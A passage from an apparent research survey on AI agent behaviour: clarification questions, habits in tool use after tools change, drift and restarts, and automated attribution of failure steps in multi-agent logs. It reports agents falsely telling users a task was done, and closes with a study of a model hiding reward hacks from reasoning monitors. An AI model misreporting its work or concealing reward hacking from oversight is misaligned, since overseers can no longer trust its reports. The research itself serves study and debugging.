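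The agents in Ji and colleagues' tests acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%), so they did not weigh the possible damage in this way.

Agents ask more questions when told that the user has time to answer. Pu and colleagues added one of several notes to Claude Sonnet 4.5's prompt and ran it 300 times with each on MCP-Atlas. When told that the user was very busy, the agent asked 124 questions, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With no note about the user's time, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. So the first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

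Agents that ask more questions aren't always better at judging when to ask. Among runs that contained a question, a language model grader labelled the asking excessive in 38% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, separately measures how often an agent asks about vague requests and how often it correctly decides whether to ask. Methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they decided correctly.

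Trinh and colleagues penalise unnecessary questions through a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Precision is the share of questions that concern a missing detail, and recall is the share of missing details that the agent's questions recover. An agent that asks 50 questions to recover four of five details has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The score treats all questions as equally disruptive and all missing details as equally important, so developers can't use it to decide when a particular question is worth the interruption.

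Frequent interruptions may also make users less careful. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Anthropic links this to fatigue. Someone who approves nearly every request may approve one they should have rejected.

An agent can also state its assumption and continue with the task. *AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that flag their assumptions from those that treat a guess as fact. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for research agents. A stated assumption takes less of the user's time than a question that stops the work. It may be enough for a report or a draft, but it helps little if the agent has already deleted the wrong branch.

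## Agents that follow their own earlier steps

An agent's earlier calls and their results stay in its prompt, so a call that worked once is a cue to make the same call again. Repeating it is usually sensible, but it can go wrong if a tool has changed since. An agent may also carry on from an earlier step that was a mistake.

### When the working tool changes

Psychologists study habits with card-sorting tasks in which the rule changes without warning. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gives agents a similar test. The agent receives a series of requests to arrange meetings and has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All 15 tools take the same inputs and have neutral descriptions, but only one group works at any given moment. Tools in the other two groups return only a failure message.

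A full session has 90 requests. Group A works for the first 15, then group B takes over without announcement. After request 40, Ye continues the same session in three ways: B keeps working, A works again, or C works for the first time. The version where B keeps working is the control, because all three share the same history. The control ends at request 65, and each of the other two splits into three again.

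Ye ran 16 of these branching sessions with each of four models. The table shows how many of requests 41 to 65 they completed. The last column gives the share of all periods after a branch or change in which the agent called the same combination of groups on every request.

| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time | Fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 66% |
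| deepseek-v4-pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 66% |
| gpt-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 9% |

The switch to C lowered completion by 28 to 41 points for the first three models and by 11 for gpt-5.5, compared with the control. Deepseek-v4-pro often chose one group early and kept using it. In one session it was still calling two tools from group A on every request, long after A had stopped working. At request 41 it wrote "All failed.", took a meeting time from a time-zone tool, drafted the email and finished with "Done." In a session with mimo-v2.5, the agent responded to failures by calling more tools from groups A and B but never tried C.

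GPT-5.5 usually called several groups, so it seldom missed the one that worked, but this required extra calls. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved similarly in a smaller test and completed 99% of requests after the switch to C.

A fixed routine can be fine, since an agent that calls only the working group also follows one. Avoiding C was reasonable at first, because any agent that had tried C had seen it fail. Doing so is harder to justify after many requests on which the other groups fail too.

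Some of these failures come from a habit of using B, but not all. Deepseek-v4-pro had settled on B before the switch in 12 of 16 sessions, and gemini-3.5-flash-lite in 10. When they later missed the working group in those sessions, deepseek-v4-pro went back to B every time and gemini-3.5-flash-lite did so 93% of the time. Mimo-v2.5 had settled on B in only two sessions, and Ye attributes its failures to difficulty settling on any working group.

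Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had just succeeded and to switch groups as soon as it failed. Ye measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change and multiplied these shares to get a score, so an agent with shares of 80% and 50% would score 0.4. The instruction raised gpt-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but gemini-3.5-flash-lite's score rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 and mimo-v2.5's from 0.13 to 0.15.

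This score penalises extra calls even when the agent completes the request, so much of gpt-5.5's gain is in efficiency. Deepseek-v4-pro gained more than efficiency. After a switch to C, it missed the working group on 36% of requests without the instruction and on none with it. A clearer error message, saying that the tool was temporarily unavailable, hardly changed either model's score, though Ye tried this in only four or five sessions per model.

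### One earlier success can be enough

Ye's agents receive a failure message, but *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that produce no error. In one task, an agent schedules a meeting and correctly lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests" and updates the tool's definition in the prompt. When the user asks for a second meeting, the agent writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants, but the agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

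Six models attempted the same final task, either with no earlier task or after an earlier task on the current version of the service or the other version. Complete documentation explains every field and value. Incomplete documentation might give a priority as a number from 1 to 4 without explaining whether 1 or 4 is highest.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Same version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
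| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When the documentation is incomplete, repeating the old call is a fair first guess, because nothing in the prompt or the documentation reveals the change. The agent's mistake is not checking the stored result afterwards, which it could do with another tool. The results with complete documentation are better evidence of a shortcut, because agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time even when the definition in the prompt listed the new field or value.

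The agent searched the documentation before its first write in at most 6% of runs with an earlier task. With complete documentation, the agent reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the result after each write helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

### Leaving the usual set of tools

An agent can also depart from a method that works. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for such departures in the logs of Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 long tasks three times each. Lee selected the 515 model-task pairs that had both successes and failures, and could analyse 488 of them. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task rules out differences in general ability or task difficulty as the reason some runs failed.

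Lee calls the usual way of doing a task its "canonical path", but it is a set of tools and has no order. It contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs on that task, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Each run gets a score for how well its tools match this set:

adherence = number of tools in both sets/number of tools in either set

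In one task, the agent has to create a milestone on GitHub. The three usual tools fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. In one run, GLM-4.6 succeeded with six calls to exactly these tools, scoring 3/3, or 1. In another, it spent 38 steps fetching and searching and never wrote the file. It used one of the three usual tools and six others, so it scored 1/9, or 0.11.

On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs by the same model on the same task. Lee also measured the gap at several points during the runs:

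| Part of the run completed | Gap in adherence |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | +0.011 |
| 50% | +0.012 |
| 75% | +0.015 |
| 100% | +0.039 |

The first three gaps are not statistically significant, and the fourth barely is. Lee concludes that agents drift away gradually and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. An unusual call also raised the chance that the next would be unusual by 22.7 percentage points, against a baseline of 18.1%, after Lee allowed for some runs having more unusual calls throughout.

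### Whether drift causes failure

Lee presents this as a natural experiment in which runs differ only in the random choice of words. But that randomness can affect much more than the choice of tools. An agent that happens to misread a file may both try unusual tools and fail because of the misreading. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both. Adherence therefore predicts success in these logs, but the study doesn't establish that leaving the usual set of tools causes failure.

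Failure can also lower the score. In the milestone task, two of the three usual tools finish the job, so a run that gets stuck never calls them and scores low. This could help explain why most of the gap appears in the last quarter. The gaps at 25%, 50% and 75% are almost the same size, which is weak support for a steady drift.

The small early gaps also don't rule out an early mistake, because the score records tool names but not what the agent asked each tool to do. The refund agent that opens the wrong order uses the same tools as one that opens the right order, so both would score 1.

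Unusual calls may also come in groups for ordinary reasons, such as an agent needing several calls to search an unfamiliar source. The link between one unusual call and the next was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so following one unusual call with another is often harmless.

Sinha and colleagues found better evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. When they planted wrong answers in a model's history during a running-sum task, its later accuracy fell. Larger models without long reasoning were still affected. The researchers also read annotated logs of failed agents and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect. Those percentages depend on their reading of the logs, whereas they controlled the errors in the running-sum task.

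Other studies describe agents that stay stuck even when they could recover. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with many tools, after an agent had drifted, a tool that would have advanced the task appeared again in 42.5% of ordinary cases, but agents didn't reliably choose it. *DeLoop* (2026) found that in about 70% of tasks, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made, even when a program refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. Training the agent on its own recoveries from such loops lowered the rate to 13.6%.

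### Restarting a run

If a bad history makes later steps worse, a fresh start might help. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs; the estimate comes from a statistical model and assumes that each new run would match the usual set as well as successful runs do. If adherence is partly a result of success, the real gain would be smaller. A monitor also can't detect when a run is three-quarters complete, and it needs several earlier successes on the same task to identify the usual set.

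Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined restarts in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents. They trained several kinds of monitor to predict success from the first part of an attempt. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue, both cut off after 20,000 tokens, the monitors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than chance. This agrees with Lee's finding that the early parts of successful and failed runs look alike.

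The researchers then used the recordings to compare restarting with continuing when both had the same total token budget. Continuing solved more issues in 216 of 224 combinations of settings. A restart discards what the agent has learned about the repository and leaves the new attempt with less of the budget. These were mostly early restarts of coding agents, so they don't directly test Lee's proposal. However, a late restart would leave even less of a fixed budget.

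The timing of a restart matters a great deal. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that restarting failing runs at a point chosen from measured success rates would raise expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while always restarting at step 10 would lower it by 0.07. The estimated gain assumes that the monitor never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, which Srinivasan and colleagues' monitors could not achieve.

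A restarted agent's success also depends on what it keeps from the stopped attempt. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that long summaries of the old attempt tended to lead the new one back into the same faulty reasoning. They instead gave the agent an optional tool for inspecting, applying or undoing the old code edits. They report that this raised the share of issues Qwen3.6-27B solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% when it restarted with nothing.

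### A shortcut planted in the history

It is hard to tell from logs which part of its history a model relied on. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in the history to find out. They trained small models on nested arithmetic problems in which only the last digit counts. One model's context contained the whole trace, meaning every step so far. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a fresh context and passed back only the answer, so its context contained only the active part of the work.

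In one version, the model solves a subproblem to get a number z, raises z to the fourth power and adds a second number y. In training, the researchers chose y so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, its fourth power is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1. Adding a y of 2 gives 3. If the 3 is still in the trace, a model can copy it and ignore the addition. In the test, y no longer depends on z. If y is 5, the correct answer is 6, but copying still gives 3. The recursive model can't copy the 3 because its input at the final addition contains only the 1 and the 5.

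The table shows three of the six cues. "Training conditions" means new problems in which the cue still matches the answer.

| Planted cue | Model's view | Training conditions | Cue no longer matches | Answer follows cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to an inner subproblem | Whole trace | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
| | Active part | 100% | 87.3% | |
| Number used in a hidden step | Whole trace | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
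| | Active part | 90.3% | 86.0% | |
| Odd or even position of the answer | Whole trace | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% |
| | Active part | 100% | 99.7% | |

The wrong answers show which rule the model had learned. The last cue is used in yes-or-no problems, where guessing would be right half the time, but the model with the whole trace was right only 9.7% of the time because it nearly always followed the cue. With the other three cues, its accuracy fell to between 1.0% and 14.7%, while the recursive model stayed above 95%.

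Yang and colleagues attribute the result to models' tendency to learn simple rules. Copying a visible number is simpler than doing the calculation, and both fit every training problem. The whole-trace model could have learned the correct rule, but nothing in training favoured it over copying.

The researchers deliberately hid each cue from the recursive model. A shorter view would not hide a cue in the active part, so the experiment doesn't show that shortening the view removes every shortcut. The models had only about 10 million parameters and used no tools. They also learned the shortcut during training, whereas the agents in the tests by Ye and by Xu and colleagues picked up their habits within a session.

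Some agent systems give a subtask to a second agent with a fresh context. This can remove misleading cues, but also facts that the agent needs. In Sinha and colleagues' task, models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. That works for a running sum because the next answer depends only on the last total and the new number. A coding agent, however, may need to remember a constraint from the start of the session.

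### When the usual path becomes the mistake

In Lee's Toolathlon logs, runs that used the usual tools succeeded more often. In Ye's test, agents failed because they kept using tools that had worked before. These results are compatible because Toolathlon's tools stay the same across runs, while Ye's change during a session. Xu and colleagues' experiment included both situations. When the documentation was incomplete, earlier experience helped if the service had not changed and hurt if it had.

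The agents could not tell from memory alone whether the earlier task was out of date. Before their first write, they referred to it equally often in both cases. They needed new evidence, such as the current tool definition or the stored result.

This is a problem for monitors that use adherence to decide when to restart a run. If a familiar tool breaks and an agent correctly switches to another, its adherence falls and the monitor may stop the run even though the agent has adapted, while an agent that keeps calling the broken tool looks normal to the monitor. A developer could avoid some of these mistakes by also checking whether the calls achieve anything, and by rebuilding the usual set from recent successes after a tool changes.

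### Failures that build up

Someone debugging a failed run usually looks for the step that went wrong. In the session where deepseek-v4-pro kept calling group A, the first failed call was reasonable because the tool had worked until then. The second may have been reasonable too, in case the fault was temporary. By the fiftieth, the agent should clearly have tried something else, but there is no obvious step at which repeating the call became a mistake. Correcting one call might complete that request but leave the agent still inclined to call group A.

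In the "attendees" example, the wrong step is easy to find, but an earlier call that was correct at the time prompted it. A person who marks only errors in the log would miss that call. To see that it was the cause, they would have to compare the log with runs that lack the earlier task.

Some long failures start with one bad step. An early misreading can lead to a series of odd calls that looks like gradual drift, and Lee's data can't distinguish the two. A developer who finds a run full of unusual calls therefore has to consider both a decisive error, meaning one early step whose correction would have saved the run, and a habit that would have returned after any single correction.

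## Finding the step that caused a failure from the log

An early mistake can be hard to find in a log because the steps that follow it may all look sensible. Researchers have tried to automate the search, known as failure attribution, by giving the log to a language model. Accuracy has risen a lot since 2025, but the best methods still miss the faulty step in almost half of short logs and about two-thirds of long ones.

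### A failed refund in eight steps

Most of this research concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Suppose the shop from the earlier refund example divides the work in this way, and a customer again wants a refund for a kettle:

1. The coordinator asks the records agent to find the kettle order.
2. The records agent lists the customer's orders: a lamp, then a kettle.
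3. The records agent opens the lamp order and reports it as the right one.
4. The coordinator asks the policy agent whether this order can still be returned.
5. The policy agent correctly replies that it can.
6. The checker, whose job is to compare the order with the request, approves it without looking.
7. A payment program, which pays for whatever the checker approves, refunds the lamp.
8. The coordinator tells the customer that the shop has refunded the kettle.

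### How Who&When labels a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined failure attribution as a research task and released Who&When, a set of 184 labelled logs. Each log records a failed attempt at a question from GAIA or AssistantBench, which require web browsing and other tools. In 126 of the logs, which have 5 to 10 steps, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a new team of agents for the question. The other 58 logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. Counting each CaptainAgent team as a separate system, the logs cover 127 systems.

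Each label names the responsible agent and the decisive error. To define a decisive error, Zhang and colleagues imagine replacing a mistaken action at step t with a correct one, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones adjust. If Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds, the mistake is decisive when

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one is the decisive error. In the refund log, correcting step 3 would lead to the right refund. Correcting step 6 would too, because the checker would reject the lamp and the records agent could look again. Step 3 comes first, so it is the decisive error.

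In their definition, Zhang and colleagues specify that the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means every later mistake is fixed too, so correcting even a harmless slip at step 1 would make the run succeed, and the slip would count as decisive. The people who labelled the logs followed a looser guideline that allowed for some subjectivity. They picked the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then picked the step. They judged from the log what a correction would have done, without running the system again.

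Three experts divided the logs among themselves and marked each label as certain or uncertain. They discussed the uncertain ones until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels for consistency. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the experts initially disagreed about some of these. The study doesn't measure how often two experts would independently choose the same step across all the logs, so we don't know what score a careful human would get.

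### Three ways to read the log

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways:

- **Whole log.** The model reads all eight steps of the refund log at once and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads step 1 and decides whether it contains an error. If not, it reads steps 1 and 2, then steps 1 to 3, and so on. It stops at the first error it finds, so a false alarm at step 2 would end the search before the real mistake.
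- **Repeated halving.** The model decides whether the mistake is in steps 1–4 or 5–8, then in steps 1–2 or 3–4, then at step 3 or 4. This takes only three decisions, but after a wrong one the search can't return to the right half.

The step-by-step method uses many tokens because the model rereads the log from the beginning each time it checks another step. To find an error at step k, it reads k(k + 1)/2 steps in total, which is 6 for step 3 and 1,275 for step 50. On the Magentic-One logs, it used about 88,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for the whole-log method.

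The table shows the accuracy of each method when GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent logs | Step, CaptainAgent logs | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

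Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, but on the short logs it was worse than chance at naming the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to find one detail in a long text. Counting may also be part of the problem, because the prompt doesn't number the messages and the model has to count them from zero. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran the whole-log method with three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, and each found the right step in only 2 of the 58 Magentic-One logs. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) had the model select from labelled steps, and it found the right step in 14, even without being given the task's correct answer. *BLADE* used a different model, so the comparison is only weak evidence that counting is part of the problem.

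When GPT-4o went through the CaptainAgent logs step by step, its accuracy dropped from 25.5% with the correct answer to 15.3% without it. Averaged over both kinds of log, with and without the answer, the best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step that caused the failure was right 14.2% of the time. On logs with more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive errors. Two models that reason at length before answering also had low accuracy when they went through the Magentic-One logs step by step, with OpenAI's o1 reaching 13.8% and DeepSeek-R1 reaching 6.9%.

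Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The model first read the whole log to name an agent, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. This raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 7.9% to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens per log.

### When later steps look worse than the mistake

The steps after a mistake can look more suspicious than the mistake itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one Who&When log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also go wrong. A model that judges each step separately may identify one of these attempts as the cause of the failure instead of the click.

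Their remedy is to pass some of the suspicion back. A small open model reads the log, and a program scores each step by how unusual the model's internal representation of it is. The program then raises the score of an earlier step if the later steps that drew on it also look unusual:

new score = own score + γ × average score of later steps that relied on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that relied more on the earlier one. Reliance is measured by the model's attention, which is how much it uses one part of the text when it processes another. The constant γ is between 0 and 1. If step 3 scores 2, the later steps average 5 and γ is 0.5, step 3's new score is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5. With Qwen3.5-9B and without access to the correct answers, this method found 47.6% of decisive steps in the CaptainAgent logs and 34.5% in the Magentic-One logs. The researchers used half of the logs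 to set up the method and tested it on the rest, so the Magentic-One figure comes from just 29 logs.

### How BLADE traces a mistake

Other methods ask a language model which earlier steps each step relied on. BLADE, a method by Guo and colleagues, does this in three stages and uses Jev, a model that gives a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

To find links between steps, Jev answers four questions about each step after the first: which earlier step it depends on, which it repeats, which it contradicts and which it repairs. Any answer can be "none". BLADE keeps every link with a probability of at least 0.3. In the refund log, step 3 depends on the list of orders from step 2, and steps 4 and 6 depend on the order reported in step 3.

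**Checking how each step used its sources.** For each step, BLADE selects at most two earlier steps that it probably depends on, and Jev chooses one of nine labels for how the step used each source. The labels fall into three groups:

- No fault found: the step used the source faithfully, didn't use it, or left too little evidence to tell.
- A possible new error: the step misread the source, accepted it without checking, applied it where it didn't apply, or made a faulty correction.
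- An old error: the step passed on a mistake from the source, or repaired one.

In step 3 of the refund log, the agent misreads the list, so this step should count as a possible new error. In step 4, it repeats an earlier error. In step 6, it accepts the lamp order without checking it, which is another possible new error.

Jev rereads the complete log with the links and findings attached and picks one step as the decisive step. It may pick a step with no finding, because the second stage can miss errors. It also has to ignore faults that a later step repaired or that didn't affect the result. For the refund log, it would have to choose between steps 3 and 6.

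Guo and colleagues illustrate the second stage with a real log. A program correctly calculated that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. Links alone would show that the answer came from the calculation, but not that the agent had misread a correct result.

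Without being given the correct answers, BLADE found the decisive step in 54.0% of the CaptainAgent logs and 31.0% of the Magentic-One logs. Jev scored 50.0% and 24.1% when it read the same logs without links or findings, so BLADE found the step in five more CaptainAgent logs and four more Magentic-One logs. Jev still gained three logs and one log when the links and findings were attached to the wrong pairs of steps, so Who&When alone has too few logs to show how much the tracing helps.

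Better evidence comes from a larger test that adds 1,044 logs from Who&When Pro, a newer set in which researchers planted the errors. Averaged over five groups of logs, BLADE scored 5.6 percentage points higher than reading the whole log (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6).

Planted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE scored 80.9% on Magentic-One logs with planted errors, but only 56.1% on those where the agents took more than seven steps. When it flagged a step as a possible new error in the planted-error logs, that step was the decisive one 59.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for Who&When's natural failures. In real failures, agents often misuse information in ways that experts don't blame for the outcome.

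### The best results in 2026

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also traces links between steps, but it starts by describing how the task should be solved, before the model reads the agents' work. The model uses this description to pick out suspicious steps. It then drops those whose errors were corrected later or not used by any later step, and considers whether fixing each of the top three would have made the run succeed. Finally, it compares the step it chose with the neighbouring steps in the log.

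Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, uses fixed rules to find links between steps. It works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and any unusual number or phrase that reappears. In a single call, a language model then reads the linked steps in detail, with a short overview of the rest, and picks a step as the cause of the failure.

The table gives these methods' step accuracy on Who&When, with the 2025 step-by-step method for comparison.

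| Method | Model | Has the correct answer | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | Yes | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | No | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| BLADE | Jev | No | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 54.8% | 29.3% |

We can't rank the three newer methods from the table, because they used different models and only CoLFA had the correct answers. Guo and colleagues compared BLADE with their own version of FALAT, which scored 37.3% and 20.7%. But they rebuilt FALAT around Jev's fixed answers, and their version did worse than the original, so we can't tell whether the original would beat BLADE under equal conditions.

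Part of the progress since 2025 comes from newer models. When Luo and colleagues ran the old step-by-step method with GLM-5.3-Flash, it scored 35.7% on the CaptainAgent logs and 19.0% on the Magentic-One logs. With the same model, CoLFA scored 54.8% and 29.3%, so the method also made a large difference. Rafi and colleagues compared FALAT with CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a graph of causes. With each of three models, FALAT scored 8 to 15 points higher on the CaptainAgent logs and 8 to 19 points higher on the Magentic-One logs.

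A wrong choice can still save a developer time if it is close to the right step. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT's choice was within five steps of the labelled one in 53.4% of the Magentic-One logs, about twice as often as it matched exactly. These logs average 52 steps, so reading five steps either side of the choice would usually be much quicker than reading the whole log. In almost half of the logs, however, those steps would not include the labelled one.

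### Accuracy and cost under the same conditions

Luo and colleagues reran several methods on all 184 logs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, giving each method the correct answers. A2P reads the whole log using a guided line of reasoning, while CORRECT reads it using patterns from past errors. RAFFLES and DeepDebug examine suspicious steps more closely, which takes more model calls. The last column shows each method's total tokens per correctly identified step.

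| Method | Correct step | Tokens per log | Tokens per correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 28.3% | 12,400 | 44,000 |
| A2P | 43.5% | 13,300 | 31,000 |
| CORRECT | 42.9% | 33,600 | 78,000 |
| RAFFLES | 44.0% | 53,500 | 122,000 |
| DeepDebug | 39.1% | 21,000 | 54,000 |
| CoLFA | 46.2% | 10,700 | 23,000 |

CoLFA found 85 steps and RAFFLES 81, a difference that could easily be chance. On the Magentic-One logs alone, RAFFLES found two more than CoLFA, and its 36.2% is the highest score for those logs among these studies. The difference in token use is much clearer, with CoLFA using a fifth as many as RAFFLES. Extra rounds of analysis seem to have helped little here, since RAFFLES used four times as many tokens as A2P and found one more step.

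The evidence for CoLFA's advantage is stronger on longer logs. On LongRCA, a set of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps, CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash found 23.6% of the decisive steps without access to the correct answers, using 22,000 tokens per log. RAFFLES found 21.8% using 212,000 tokens per log, and the whole-log method found 1.1%. The 95% confidence interval for CoLFA's lead over RAFFLES is 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. But CoLFA can identify only steps that its rules select, so it misses the decisive step whenever the rules fail to link that step to the answer.

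### What an ordinary log leaves out

Suppose the harness in the refund example had cut off the list of orders after the lamp, so the records agent never saw the kettle. If the log held only what the agents wrote, the agent's choice of the lamp would look careless. With a record of what the agent received, the developer would see that the kettle was missing and know to fix the harness.

The Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 184 logs and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. Some of the labels used to score methods may therefore be little better than guesses.

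Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a dataset with fuller records of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single coding agent, so they treat its planning and tool-use parts as separate components. The records include everything the agent received at each step, including its instructions and the part of the history it could see. The dataset also includes a description of how each system works and the software to run it again.

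To measure how much these additions help, the researchers had GPT-4o search the records with a few simple tools. The model had the correct answers or, for coding tasks, the test results.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Adding the inputs and a description of the system to the outputs in the record raised accuracy in finding the failing step by 13 percentage points, or 76% in relative terms. The inputs helped more than the description, and the two helped most together. The experts who labelled these runs had the full records, so some of their answers may be impossible to work out from the outputs alone, including for a developer debugging the system.

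Three experts labelled the runs in much the same way as for Who&When. Before any discussion, their agreement as measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The researchers don't say how many runs more than one expert labelled at that stage. Still, the experts agreed less about the step than about the agent, even with full records.

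Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. When the failure step was in the first third of a run, GPT-4o found it 8% of the time, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that an error in the first plan may not cause visible trouble until much later, while a late error often produces an obvious contradiction. If so, a shortcut that affects an agent's first choice, like opening the first order on the list, would be especially easy to miss.

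### Two definitions that name different steps

Chen and colleagues also define the failure step differently. For them, it is the earliest point from which success is impossible:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation after step t fails

After step 3 of the refund log, the run could still have succeeded, because the checker was supposed to compare the order with the request. After step 6, nothing could stop the payment program from refunding the lamp. The failure step is therefore step 6 and the checker is responsible, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' definition it is step 3 and the records agent is responsible.

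Read literally, this definition also has a problem, because the coordinator might have noticed the lamp by luck at step 4, and in most runs some agent could still notice a mistake quite late. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking which component was responsible for catching the error. If a later component was supposed to check for it, the failure step is where that component fails to catch it. If the refund team had no checker, Chen and colleagues would blame step 3 as well.

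The better definition depends on what the developer wants to repair. The records agent chose the wrong order at step 3, so a developer looking for a shortcut in that agent should start there. Step 6 is evidence that the safeguard doesn't work, and the checker may have a shortcut of its own, such as approving every order. A method that correctly finds the first serious mistake would lose points on TraceElephant whenever a checker should have caught that mistake, so its scores on TraceElephant and Who&When measure slightly different skills.

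### From a wrong step to a shortcut

Finding the step that caused a failure doesn't show whether the agent took a shortcut. Suppose a method correctly identifies step 3, where the records agent opened the wrong order. The developer still can't tell whether the agent always opens the first order or misread the list this once, because both would leave the same log.

A developer can learn more by comparing many logs. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each Magentic-One agent was to blame for a failure. All three of their methods gave the same result as the experts, that the web-browsing agent caused the most failures, even though the methods were wrong about many individual logs. A developer could likewise check whether the records agent's mistakes always involve the first order. Successful runs matter too, because an agent with this habit also opens the first order when it is the right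 one.

### Reasoning that leaves the shortcut out

Reading the agent's written reasoning is sometimes a quicker way to find the cause. GPT-5.2, for example, referred to a Django version while solving a benchmark task that it partly remembered. But a habit can affect a model's choice without appearing in the reasons it writes down. The records agent could write "this is the customer's kettle order" without mentioning that it had opened the first order on the list.

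Training can also teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes shortcuts that were reward hacks, which exploit loopholes in the scoring. The model didn't mention 11.2% of the hacks it took at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement.

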